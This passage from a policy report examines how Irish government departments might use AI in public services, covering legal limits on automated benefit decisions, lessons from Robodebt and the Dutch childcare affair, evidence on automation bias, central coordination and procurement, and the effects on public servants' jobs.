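Older Irish rules also limit what a department can leave to software. In *Mallak v Minister for Justice* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a minister had to give reasons for refusing someone citizenship, even though the legislation gave the minister absolute discretion. In *Connelly v An Bord Pleanála* (2018), a planning case, the court said people should be able to understand in general terms why a decision was made and have enough information to decide whether to challenge it. Section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act 2014 also lets people ask for written reasons for many decisions that affect them.

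A letter stating that a claim scored 0.83 for risk would not meet this standard. The applicant needs to know, for example, that the council thinks the household's income is €4,000 above the limit. Software that applies a fixed threshold can easily supply a reason like this, but a reason written by a language model may not reflect what produced the result, so the official has to check it against the file.

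When legislation gives a decision to a particular official, that official also generally can't hand it to someone else or apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore the facts of the case. In *McLoughlin v Minister for Social Welfare*, a Supreme Court case from the 1950s, an appeals officer believed he had to follow the Minister for Finance's view, which the court called an abdication of his duty. An official who believed they had to follow the department's software would probably be making the same mistake.

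It is less clear whether a decision made by software alone legally counts as a decision if no legislation provides for it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt. The majority held that the tax office had made no decision because no official had reached one in their own mind. Irish courts need not follow that ruling, but it shows that people may not be able to rely on even a favourable automated answer if it lacks a proper legal basis.

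### Three uses of AI on a claim

These rules overlap, and how strictly they apply depends on what the software does with the claim.

| Use | Article 22 | AI Act, from December 2027 | Reasons and discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a file | Does not apply if an official genuinely decides | Often exempt as preparatory work | Official must still consider the relevant evidence |
| Ranking claims for checking | May apply if staff rely heavily on the ranking or payment stops | Probably high-risk | Official needs a reason beyond the score |
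| Refusing a benefit | Prohibited without an exception and safeguards | High-risk if the software uses AI | Needs legal authority and proper reasons |

Summarising is the easiest task to justify, but it depends on what the official asks for. The assistant is preparing material if it summarises the therapist's report, but evaluating eligibility if it is asked whether the father qualifies. A department could keep staff to the safer kind of request with clear instructions and a link from each statement in the summary to the page that supports it.

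Using software to rank claims for checking can harm people even when an official does the checking. Suppose a department receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 contain serious errors, and software picks 1,000 to check. If those include 120 of the 200, the software does six times as well as random selection, which would find about 20. But 880 people whose claims have no serious errors are also checked. Most of them will probably lose little if their payments continue and the check takes a week, but the ranking itself does serious harm if payments stop for months.

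The department also has to find out who those 880 people are. If they come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the ranking may be discriminatory. Testing for this can require sensitive data that the department would not normally be allowed to use. The Omnibus gives public bodies that use high-risk systems a limited legal basis for using such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The department should also check some randomly chosen claims, because otherwise it will not learn about errors among the people the software ranks as safe.

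The simplest lawful design is to have an official make every refusal. The software could flag that the stated income exceeds the limit, and the official could check the figure, ask the family about it and write down the reason. This would be slower than automatic refusal, but staff would have more time for the remaining cases if software had already settled many of the approvals.

### What the safeguards are for

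Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used no language model, compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the figures did not match, the system often spread the annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits while out of work, the system could calculate a debt they didn't owe, which they then had to disprove.

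Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later called the scheme "crude and cruel". A proper legal basis, a clear explanation of each debt, or an official who checked payslips could have prevented much of the harm.

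The AI Act might not have applied to Robodebt, because its definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would have been more useful. Ministers should not assume that an automated system is safe just because the AI Act does not cover it.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a system that learned from data, though it was not a language model. From 2013, the tax authority used it to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system gave no reasons for the scores. Parents who had made small mistakes sometimes had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

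The software was only partly to blame. For years, officials and courts had interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit, and a fairer model would not have changed that. But testing for bias could have exposed the use of nationality much earlier, and officials who knew the reason for a score could have questioned it. Unlike Robodebt, which had too little human checking, the Dutch system had officials reviewing files, yet it still caused serious harm.

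In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection €550,000 over the facial scans it used when registering people for the Public Services Card. The department's software turned photographs into biometric templates and compared them to detect people registering more than once. The commission found that the department had not identified a valid legal basis for this, had told people too little about it, and had not done an adequate data protection assessment. It gave the department nine months to find a legal basis or stop.

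The commission thought the legislation was too vague, and this put a system that had been running for years in doubt. It did not find the system insecure or rule out facial matching in principle, and the department maintained that it had always had a valid legal basis. A department that redesigns a service around AI could face the same problem on a larger scale if it leaves the legal work until last.

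### Whether human review is enough

Irish ministers and officials regularly promise that a person will stay in charge. This protects people only to the extent that reviewers notice the AI's mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on breast scans, with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These were trained specialists looking directly at the evidence, so busy benefits staff are unlikely to be immune.

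From 2014, software in Poland's public job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It is hard to believe that they reviewed every case carefully, but the low rate does not prove that they deferred to the software, which might usually have been right.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made them unusually wary. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child welfare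 staff in Pennsylvania after a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, probably because they had other information about the families.

Human review therefore seems to help when staff have independent information and enough time to use it. A staff member who approves fifty recommendations an hour has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to open the therapist's report. Green examined 41 policies requiring human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they can make things worse by giving false reassurance about a bad system. This risk is a good reason not to rely on review alone, but it does not justify abandoning review.

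A department could measure how well human review protects people by mixing files with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work before launch and counting how many they catch. If software wrongly recommended refusing 400 of 10,000 claims and staff caught half of those mistakes, 200 people would still be refused money they were entitled to. The department could then decide whether to improve the software, give staff more time or stop using the software for that task.

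### Transparency and delay

Outsiders can't test any of this if they don't know which systems public bodies use. The AI register provided for in the 2026 Act mostly covers prohibited practices, serious incidents and systems in critical infrastructure. A benefits system that had never caused a reported incident would not normally appear in it. The national AI risk register that the Oireachtas committee proposed would be more useful if it covered systems before they went wrong.

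The Netherlands and the UK already publish descriptions of algorithms their public bodies use. The AI Act will eventually require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, most of it open to the public. Ireland could start its own register earlier and include the ordinary software that the AI Act leaves out. Each entry would need to explain what the system does, which decisions it affects and how often staff overrule it. Some details of fraud checks should stay confidential, since publishing the exact criteria would help people evade them.

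A serious opposing concern is that these assessments and registers will slow useful changes. The European Union justified the Omnibus partly by saying that the AI Act was harder to comply with than expected because technical standards and national governments' preparations were late. Lynch and Davis note that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also blamed administrative burdens and inconsistent rules in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Delay hurts applicants too. If a safe system could cut their wait from 12 weeks to four, each month of unnecessary paperwork would mean another month of 12-week waits.

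But the rules are stricter for some uses than for others. They barely restrict officials from using AI for summaries, and the caution about assistants comes more from official advice than from legislation. The heaviest duties apply to ranking and refusing claims, where mistakes can cut off someone's income. Article 22 is a bigger obstacle to automatic approvals, but the government could address this by legislating for specific, simple benefits. It could start with the review of laws for digital services that it has already asked departments to carry out.

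## How the centre of government can get departments to change

Even if a Cabinet committee agrees that every department should redesign its services, the departments can carry on much as before. The Department and the Taoiseach's officials can offer them expertise, money and ready-made tools, or make spending conditional on change. Most of the new measures in the Strategy are offers of help, and few had visible results by early December 2026. The UK and Australia have set up central AI bodies with more authority or more money, but neither country appears to have published evidence that people wait less as a result.

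### Why departments can carry on as before

Each Irish minister is legally in charge of a department. The Dáil approves each department's money separately, and the department's most senior official normally has to explain to parliament's Public Accounts Committee how the department spent it. No one has to account for delays that arise between departments, such as when a citizen waits an extra month because two of them didn't share a record.

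In the example of the grant for disabled people's homes, suppose Revenue would have to spend €1 million to build a system that sends income figures to councils, and councils would then save €3 million in staff time. (These figures are invented.) The state would save €2 million overall, but Revenue would bear the whole cost and get none of the saving. Ministers could order Revenue to build the system, but giving it the €1 million would probably work better, because managers who get orders without funding can usually find more urgent work to do first.

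Senior officials also have more to lose from a failed project than to gain from a successful one. They may face a hostile public hearing about the wasted money if it fails, but they get little credit from the public if it works, because few of the thousands of applicants who get an answer sooner will know which official was responsible.

The Government of Ireland's *National Digital and AI Strategy 2030* acknowledges that public bodies each have "their own systems, processes, and legal frameworks". They also make their own choices about AI, as the contrast between Defence and Enterprise showed. The Cabinet has even less direct control over health services, councils and universities, and councils also answer to their elected members.

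Departments should keep some of their independence. Officials who run a service usually know its problems better than a central unit does, and an order to use more AI could easily produce pilots that nobody needs. The centre would do better to ask for a result, such as halving the wait for a particular grant, and let the department decide whether AI is the best way to achieve it.

### What the Strategy offers departments

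The Strategy gives the Department most of the work of spreading AI through the public service.

| Measure | Lead body | Due | Public evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training for all public servants | The Department | 2026 | Courses exist, but no overall completion figure is apparent |
| Study of central AI purchasing | The Department and the Office of Government Procurement | First quarter of 2026 | A market consultation |
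| AI Advisory Unit | The Department | 2026 | None apparent |
| GovTech Challenge for small companies | The Department | 2026 | None apparent |
| Report on AI adoption | The Department | Every year | None apparent |
| National AI Fellowship | Research Ireland and the department for higher education | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |

The AI Advisory Unit is meant to give public bodies advice and technical expertise, which they clearly need. Barry Lowry, the government's chief information officer, told the Oireachtas committee in October 2025 that the Guidelines provide "guardrails" but that they could not explain in technical detail how to improve a service, according to The Irish Times' *Government working on plan to use AI and apps*. After reading all 84 pages, a small regulator may still not know how to connect a model to its case files.

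No budget or staffing figure for the unit appears to be public, but its size will limit how many projects it can help with. If it had 20 specialists and each project took one of them three months, it could help with 80 projects a year. That would be useful, but there are hundreds of public bodies, so the unit would have to turn most of them away or give them only general advice. It also seems to have no power to make a department accept its advice.

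The AI Advisory Unit may be a smaller version of an earlier promise. eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report* (2025) lists a commitment in the Programme for Government, the coalition's agreed plan, to set up a "single digital unit" to transform public services with the latest technologies. It is unclear whether the unit is meant to fulfil that commitment or work alongside another body that does.

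The fellowship would place researchers with advanced AI skills inside departments and other public bodies. They should learn much more about a service by working alongside officials for months than they would from a few meetings. But the programme may not start until 22 months after the Strategy came out. And if a researcher builds a tool and then returns to a university, somebody else will have to maintain it. Revenue estimates that maintenance makes up 80 per cent of a system's cost, so departments should probably name that person before the fellow arrives.

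Training is the easiest measure to provide and probably the weakest, because officials can complete a course and still work in an office that blocks the tools. The Government of Ireland says it will encourage all public servants to take AI courses during 2026, but it sets no target for how many should finish one.

The annual report on AI adoption could be more valuable than any of these. It is supposed to include a catalogue of how different parts of the public service use AI, which would provide much of the missing central count. If the Department has already done some of this work, the paper's description of uneven use may have come from it. Publishing the report would let a TD ask why one council has a tool that a neighbouring council lacks.

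The government has met some of the Strategy's other deadlines. It promised updated guidance on the secure use of AI by the middle of 2026, and the guidelines for public bodies published in June seem to be that guidance. The Law Society Gazette reported that the Department and the Department of Enterprise both supported their publication. The AI Office got its board in August and the international summit took place in October, both on schedule. But EU law and the EU presidency fixed the timing of those two events, whereas departments face no outside deadline for redesigning a grant.

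### Help that has already produced something

Ask CI, the Citizens Information Board's public chatbot, suggests that central help can work when a public body wants it. By January 2026 it had handled only 1,300 sessions. The board's *AskCI recognised at Better Public Services Awards 2026* (2026) reports an average of 900 users a day, which at that rate would be almost 330,000 visits a year. The board thanked Lowry's office and the Department of Social Protection for their support.

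The chatbot is relatively easy to introduce because it uses only verified content from the board's own website. It doesn't need anyone's tax records, and no other department has to change its rules. The usage figure doesn't measure how many answers were right or how many people avoided a phone call.

AI might also reduce some of the paperwork between departments. The OECD describes an Irish project to show how AI agents could help draft data-sharing agreements, with people overseeing every step. This seems a sensible use, because the agreements follow a set structure and officials review them anyway. It would not help much if the departments disagreed about whether to share the data.

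### Which committee is in charge

A Cabinet committee already oversaw the Strategy before the AI committee existed. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026) says that the department drives the work and the Cabinet Committee on the Economy, Trade and Competitiveness oversees it. A group of senior officials on digital issues, chaired by the department, supports that committee. A separate board of public service leaders checks that public bodies' plans fit the government's wider reform programme.

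The government does not seem to have said whether the new committee takes over any of this. Its remit, the regulation and impact of AI, could include the whole Strategy or very little of it. The Department sent its paper on public service reform to the new committee, so at least that part of the work has probably moved there. Broadband and support for technology companies, which the Strategy also covers, would fit better with the economy committee.

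A department that is late with a project could report progress to one committee and explain the delay to the other, although the overlap may not cause much trouble because several of the same ministers probably sit on both. The government could prevent this split reporting by publishing a brief list of the Strategy's 90 deliverables, showing the status of each and the committee responsible for it. The Strategy already promises "open and transparent" progress reports, so this would not be a new commitment.

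### Buying AI together

Public bodies that buy AI separately must each negotiate a price, check the supplier's security and write a contract. Under a central arrangement, the Office of Government Procurement would do most of this once, by choosing suitable suppliers and agreeing general terms. Public bodies could then buy from those suppliers with much less work. If 100 bodies would each spend 200 hours on this work, and a central arrangement cut that to 50 hours each, it would save 15,000 hours of staff time, minus the time needed to set it up.

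Ireland has only begun to explore the idea. In February 2026 the government began consulting suppliers on what they could provide and how they manage risk. The Department of Public Expenditure's *Minister of State welcomes Pre Market Engagement on AI Systems* stresses that this was a request for information, not a competition for a contract. No central arrangement appears to have followed, although the feasibility study was due by the end of March.

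Some delay may be reasonable, because a badly designed arrangement could be worse than none. If the state signed a four-year deal for particular models, departments could be stuck with outdated models for much of that time. The contract would need to let suppliers replace models and departments change supplier, with a test on real work before each change.

AI costs are also harder to predict than those of ordinary software. Charges often rise with use, as Revenue has found, so a successful tool can cost far more than a failed one. Brown, in *From AI ambition to AI economics*, mentions a car-hailing company that used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. Brown is a consultant at PwC, which sells advice on such problems, but the concern is real for a department whose budget parliament fixes each year. Spending limits and the use of cheaper models for simple tasks would help.

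Central purchasing works best for things that suppliers already sell. Lowry described a different plan to the Oireachtas committee for problems that no existing product solves. Public bodies would list problems, a panel would choose the most suitable, and start-ups would receive money and advice to develop solutions. The state would use an EU procedure called an innovation partnership, which combines paying for research with buying the finished product.

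Under an ordinary research contract, a company might develop a working tool and then have to compete again to sell it. An innovation partnership lets the buyer purchase the product without a second competition if it meets the performance and cost limits that both sides agreed at the start. The buyer can also set targets for each stage and drop companies that miss them. But the state pays for some ideas that fail, and a start-up may go out of business while a department depends on its product.

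Lowry called the concept "very exciting" but said it was still an outline and would be the first use of the procedure in Ireland. The GovTech Challenge in the Strategy sounds very similar and may be the same plan under a new name. Small companies would pitch solutions to a shortlist of problems, and the winners would get funding and mentoring from the public body that has the problem. Bodies with little money to spare may therefore struggle to take part, even if their services need the most help.

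### Money and permission to take risks

Control of spending is probably the Department's strongest means of getting other departments to change. Public bodies generally need its approval for large digital projects, so it could refuse to fund a new system that cannot exchange data with others, or release money in stages as waiting times fall. It can do this without a new AI body or new legislation. But a minister whose project is refused can complain to the Taoiseach, so the Taoiseach's support for the paper is important.

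*The Scaling State*, an October 2026 report by the British think tank Re:State, argues that rules on funding, procurement and accountability stop promising projects from spreading. It cites a 2025 government review in which only one in five survey respondents thought the funding model allowed effective investment in digital services. The survey measured opinions about the British system, but the problem is probably familiar in Ireland too, because a service needs updates and support every year after the project money runs out.

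A new taskforce could help or make this worse. *New public spending efficiency taskforce to be established within three months* (The Irish Times, 6 October 2026) reported that the taskforce would examine day-to-day spending for better value. It is due to be set up by early January 2027, and there is no public sign yet that it has started or that AI is part of its job. It could find services where several offices do the same check. But AI usage charges would normally count as day-to-day spending, so a taskforce looking for quick cuts might target them before the tools had time to produce benefits.

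If a department saves €2 million by redesigning a service and immediately loses that amount from its budget, other departments will learn not to disclose what they could save. Letting the department keep half the savings for two or three years, perhaps to help people who can't apply online, would give managers a reason to volunteer savings.

Ministers have also tried to make officials less cautious. In July 2026 Chambers was expected to brief Cabinet colleagues on a new risk-appetite statement, which sets out how much risk an organisation is willing to accept. The aim was to deliver homes faster, according to The Irish Times' *Civil servants will be permitted to take risks* (2026). The statement covers critical infrastructure, so it probably does not protect an official who wants to try AI on benefit claims.

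A similar statement for AI could be useful if it were specific. It might allow a department to test an assistant on internal summaries, even though some will contain mistakes, as long as staff check them, but forbid any test from stopping anyone's payment. An official could point to it if a sensible trial went badly, whereas a general instruction to "be bolder" would offer little protection at a public hearing. The statement could not override data protection law.

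### How the Arts Council's IT project failed

Irish officials have a recent reason to be cautious. The Arts Council, which funds artists and arts organisations, abandoned a new computer system in 2024 after spending about €6.7 million on it, of which about €5.3 million was lost. The original estimate was roughly €3 million.

The council wanted to replace five systems, including the one that handled grant applications, with a single new one. Testing in 2022 revealed serious faults, and attempts to fix them did not produce a working system. The Department of Culture examined the project and reported in February 2025 that the council had lacked the expertise for such an ambitious project. The pandemic and poor work by contractors also contributed, and the department identified weaknesses in its own oversight.

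The project did not involve AI, but a redesign built around AI could fail in a similar way. An organisation with few technical staff has trouble judging whether a contractor's work is good. Stopping a project also becomes harder as spending grows, because it means admitting that the money is lost. By the time the council gave up, it had spent more than twice the original estimate.

An AI Advisory Unit could have told the council that its plan was too ambitious, but the council could have ignored the advice. Approving the plan in stages would have given more protection. The funder might have released €300,000 to move one small grant scheme to the new system, and paid for the next scheme only after artists had used the first successfully.

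### Dependence on American suppliers

Irish public bodies already rely heavily on American technology. Lanigan (2026) reported in *The Oireachtas leans into Microsoft for its comms* that parliament was moving its telephones to Microsoft Teams while other European governments were leaving US suppliers. Each additional product from one company, even a phone system, makes it harder to leave, and several departments have already used or tested Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

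Critics of this dependence worry about control. American law can require US companies to hand over data they hold in Europe, and a dispute between governments could interrupt a service. A supplier can also raise its prices once a department's files and procedures are built around its product. Because of such concerns, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been moving about 30,000 public servants from Microsoft Office to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt.

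However, American companies make many of the best AI models, and their products work with software that staff already know. Switching costs money and can disrupt services for months. Ireland also has unusually strong reasons to keep good relations with these companies, since many have their European headquarters there and pay a lot of tax. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Executive Summary* (2026) supports reducing dependence but says that Ireland must do so "in an open manner", with continued access to international markets.

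That position leaves each department to decide how much dependence on a supplier is too much. The risk seems tolerable for an assistant that drafts emails, since staff could write their own for a few weeks if it disappeared. It is much more serious for a system that thousands of payments rely on. Departments could keep payment records in formats that other software can read, and regularly run a sample of cases through a second supplier's model. This would cost money, but it would show whether they could switch suppliers, which a promise in a contract would not.

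### What the National Economic and Social Council recommends

In April 2026, the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach and includes employers, unions and voluntary groups, published a report on AI. Its five priorities are responsible and strategic adoption, trustworthy and ethical practice, preparing governance for future developments, AI literacy, and public legitimacy. According to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026), the council expects AI to take time to spread through society and wants Ireland to use that time to strengthen skills, governance, infrastructure and public trust.

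This implies that public bodies should learn to choose and manage AI before they depend on it, and the Arts Council's experience supports that. But AI is improving quickly, and a department that waits until its staff, data and rules are all ready may wait for years. It would make more sense to build these skills by redesigning one or two services where mistakes are easy to reverse.

The government welcomed the report and responded by listing measures already in the Strategy, including the AI Advisory Unit and the fellowship. It announced no new measures for the public service. That is reasonable if the existing measures are enough, but the council's advice puts more pressure on the government to deliver them.

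### Britain's AI Taskforce

The UK has put responsibility for AI much closer to its prime minister. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy and lead adoption across the public sector. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. In August, the government named a senior official, Ollie Ilott, to lead it alongside Narayan, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

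The AI Taskforce is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce, which secured vaccines for Britain during the pandemic. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because the Vaccines Taskforce had one urgent goal and could measure success in doses, while the AI Taskforce has to persuade hundreds of organisations to change how they work. The AI Taskforce also has a chair, a minister and a senior official who could each claim to be in charge.

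So far, the British taskforce's visible achievements are appointments and a place in the prime minister's office. The announcement included no budget or target for waiting times, and there do not appear to be any published results, though it would be unfair to expect much after four months. Ireland's arrangement may be stronger in one respect, because the department that promotes AI also controls public spending. In Britain the Treasury controls spending, so the taskforce would have to persuade it.

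### Australia's AI plan

Australia has published far more detail. In November 2025 it announced a plan for AI in the Australian Public Service, with A$225.2 million over four years. The Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing from May 2026, shows how the money is divided:

| Purpose | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Shared AI platform and a secure assistant for staff | 166.4 |
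| A central team to speed up adoption | 28.9 |
| Training and workforce planning | 22.1 |
| Oversight, including a committee on high-risk uses | 7.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the money is for shared tools. The Australian Public Service has roughly 200,000 staff, so the plan costs about A$280 per person a year. At the same rate, Ireland's 50,000 civil servants would cost A$14 million a year, or perhaps €8 million. That is tiny compared with a €5 billion pay deal, but it would not cover replacing old computer systems, or the hospitals, schools and councils where most Irish public servants work.

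Australia also requires 104 government bodies to appoint a chief AI officer, a senior manager who promotes AI and pushes for changes in how the organisation works. This gives the centre of government a contact in each body. A separate official remains responsible for safety and oversight. By 22 May 2026, less than six weeks before the deadline, only 37 of the 104 had told the finance department that they had made an appointment. Many of the others may have done so at the last minute.

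By May, Australia had completed five of the plan's 15 initiatives. Four were policies, guidance or standard contracts. The fifth was a shared service that lets agencies use models from several suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, through one government connection. The service could make it easier to change supplier, and Ireland could copy it. Eight agencies were also using a low-cost platform to build and test their own AI tools.

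A trial of the secure assistant, GovAI Chat, began in April for up to 5,000 staff, and the government hoped to offer the next version to as many as 20,000 from July. The trial allowed only public information and routine official material, which probably ruled out many sensitive case files. More than 19,000 staff, about a tenth of the workforce, had taken a basic AI course in nine months. Agencies must make training mandatory by December 2026, a firmer approach than Ireland's, which is to encourage it.

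These figures measure activity, not whether services improved. In May the central team was still designing ways to measure the benefits of particular uses. It also cannot fix each agency's records. The Australian Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026) says that agencies remain responsible for improving their own data, with some central help. An Irish chief AI officer would face the same problem, and would achieve little without control over the department's data or budget.

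## What the plans mean for public servants' jobs

Staff who expect to lose their jobs in a redesign have little reason to help with it. Irish ministers have tried to reassure them by saying that AI will not displace public servants. The government can probably keep that promise if AI only saves each official half an hour a day, because enough people leave every year to reduce staff numbers without dismissals. The promise would be much harder to keep if ministers followed the paper's reported advice to redesign whole services, since a good redesign removes far more work.

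### What ministers have said

According to RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?*, Chambers said when the Guidelines came out in May 2025 that the government did not intend wider use of AI to reduce the number of public servants. Staff with repetitive work would instead do "different tasks in the context of their work".

At about the same time, Emer Higgins, the minister of state for digitalisation, said the Guidelines would help to reduce "administrative burdens and financial cost", as Sheehan reported. Pay is one of the state's biggest costs, so her statement is in slight tension with Chambers's assurance, although the two do not necessarily conflict.

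Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, was blunter in The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth*, published on 9 October 2026. She said AI would affect people because in various areas "it won't take as many humans", though she was apparently talking about the Irish labour market in general.

Five days later, the Taoiseach said that AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service. Martin also urged AI's critics to focus on the positives and announced the forum on its effects at work, The Irish Times reported. Martin and Smyth could both be right if the job losses fall on private companies. RTÉ made a similar point in 2025, saying that any large layoffs would probably happen elsewhere first because public servants are strongly unionised and generally better protected. But that is mainly a reason to expect layoffs later in the public service rather than to rule them out.

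Martin's statement is also stronger than Chambers's because Martin predicted what will happen. Chambers described what the government intends, and that description could remain true even if staff numbers fell.

### What unions have said

Unions broadly welcomed the Guidelines but thought they did not address job losses enough. Catherine Keogh, a national secretary of Fórsa, the largest public service union, told RTÉ that AI would put "a variety of skilled jobs" at risk. Keogh wanted "a real worker dividend" in return, and suggested trials of a four-day week.

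The Association of Higher Civil and Public Servants, which represents senior officials, debated several motions on AI that month. One proposed that only people should make decisions and assess performance in the public service. Others, according to Sheehan, dealt with retraining and the risk that AI would replace existing jobs. Fórsa's health members were due to debate a motion describing "a growing fear" of displacement across the health sector. It called for a consultation structure that would also cover staff of the voluntary bodies the state funds to provide care.

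By October 2026 union leaders were complaining more about being left out than about AI itself. Kevin Callinan, Fórsa's general secretary, said the union was not "in outright opposition to" AI, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). But he pointed out that none of the 30 organisations that had contributed to the health service's AI strategy represented workers. A week later, Owen Reidy of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions was preparing to ask politicians for a central role for workers. The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the congress thought "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine efforts to improve the quality of jobs.

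These positions are fairly moderate and give ministers something to negotiate over. Unions do not seem to have commented publicly on the paper itself since news of it appeared on 14 November. Since then, they have focused mainly on a vote on pay.

### What a team can do with the time it saves

Suppose ten officials decide applications for a grant. Each works 35 hours a week and costs €60,000 a year. The team receives 100 applications a week and decides 100, spending three and a half hours on each. Another 400 are waiting, so a new applicant waits four weeks.

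An AI tool then cuts the time per application by a tenth, which is more than the 6 per cent in the British estimate but keeps the arithmetic simple. The team now has 35 spare hours a week, equivalent to one person's job. The table leaves out the price of the tool.

| Use of the 35 hours | Staff | Decisions a week | Applicants' wait | Yearly pay bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide more applications | 10 | 111 | Backlog gone in 36 weeks | €600,000 |
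| Do the same work better | 10 | 100 | 4 weeks | €600,000 |
| Shorten everyone's week by 3.5 hours | 10 | 100 | 4 weeks | €600,000 |
| Leave the next vacancy unfilled | 9 | 100 | 4 weeks | €540,000 once someone leaves |
| Cut a post now | 9 | 100 | 4 weeks | €540,000 |

Using these 35 hours to decide more applications is the only option that shortens the wait, but it leaves the pay bill unchanged. A minister who promises both shorter waits and a smaller pay bill is therefore counting the same hours twice. The manager could split them, with 20 hours for extra decisions and 15 for telephoning applicants about missing documents, but each benefit would be smaller.

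Higgins's remark about cost can still be compatible with Chambers's about numbers. If the team decides 111 applications a week, the pay cost of each decision falls from about €115 to €104. The state spends as much as before but gets more decisions for it. Officials should make clear whether they mean a lower cost per decision or lower total spending, because only the second helps a finance minister balance a budget.

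Using the spare hours to decide more applications is also only a temporary solution. After 36 weeks the backlog is gone, and the team can decide 111 applications a week when only 100 arrive. The team again has 35 spare hours a week, and someone has to decide how to use them. If an easier form has brought in more applicants, the team may need those hours. Otherwise, keeping all ten posts will be hard to defend unless the manager can show that the work has improved.

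Improvements in the quality of work are hard to show. If staff used the time to check every refusal carefully and ring people who had misunderstood the form, applicants would benefit and the job would probably become more satisfying, but the number of decisions would stay at 100. The new spending taskforce might not be able to tell this team from one that had wasted the time.

The shorter week is closest to Fórsa's request. A full four-day week would require saving a fifth of working time, twice this team's saving. With the British saving of 6 per cent, each official could finish about two hours early one day a week. That might help the state recruit people it cannot afford to pay more, but applicants would be right to ask why they were still waiting four weeks.

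### How numbers can fall without dismissals

A government can reduce its staff by leaving some vacancies unfilled when people retire or resign. If, to use an invented figure, 5 per cent of Ireland's 50,000 civil servants left each year, there would be 2,500 vacancies. Filling four out of five would reduce the civil service by 500 people a year, or nearly 1,400 over the 33 months of the new pay deal. No official would lose a job, but about 1,400 people would miss out on one without knowing it.

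Ireland has cut public service posts without compulsory redundancies before, on a much larger scale. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the government stopped most public service recruitment. In the 2010 Croke Park Agreement, it promised unions there would be no compulsory redundancies if they cooperated with reform. It kept that promise, but the number of public servants still fell by roughly a tenth, from about 320,000 in 2008 to about 290,000 in 2013. The government made these cuts because it was short of money, not because of technology, and it encouraged people to retire early.

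Relying on normal departures to cut posts works less well when the saving is large. With 5 per cent turnover, a team of ten loses one person every two years, which is soon enough to absorb a saving of a tenth. If shared records settled 30 per cent of the applications and all applications took equal work, the team would have three posts too many, and normal departures would take six years to remove them. If an AI agent correctly handled 60 per cent, the team would have six posts too many, and removing them would take twelve years.

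No government is likely to wait that long, so it would have to move people to other work. The public service probably has plenty of it, but a clerk in Sligo whose work has gone may not want a vacancy in Dublin, or may not be qualified for one in a local hospital. Retraining therefore matters much more in a redesign than in the rollout of a drafting tool, and departments would need to start it before people's current work disappeared.

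### Which jobs are exposed to AI

Researchers often estimate AI's effect on jobs by listing the tasks or abilities an occupation requires and scoring how many of them AI could handle. This score, called exposure, measures the overlap between a job and the technology, so a high score could mean the worker will lose the job, do it faster or do a better version of it.

In June 2024, the Irish Departments of Finance and Enterprise used this approach in *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?* and estimated that about 63 per cent of workers in Ireland were in occupations relatively exposed to AI. They estimated that AI would mostly help roughly half of these workers and could replace the other half. The estimates cover the whole economy and predate today's much stronger models, so they are a weak guide to the public service in late 2026.

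Clerical officers, who read forms, update records and write standard letters, are probably among the most exposed public servants. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2023 that generative AI could affect about four fifths of clerical tasks to at least a medium degree, a far higher share than in other broad occupational groups. Women hold most clerical jobs in rich countries, so they would bear more of any job losses.

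Teachers and doctors also do many tasks that AI can help with, such as planning lessons or writing up notes. But parents want an adult in the classroom, and patients want someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Care assistants and road crews are less exposed because much of their work is physical. A large share of the 400,000 public servants therefore have jobs that AI could change without replacing them.

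A job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to what will happen to it, as the work of answering parliamentary questions shows. AI could draft many of the answers, but departments forbid this and TDs are asking far more questions, so the officials who write the answers probably have more work than ever.

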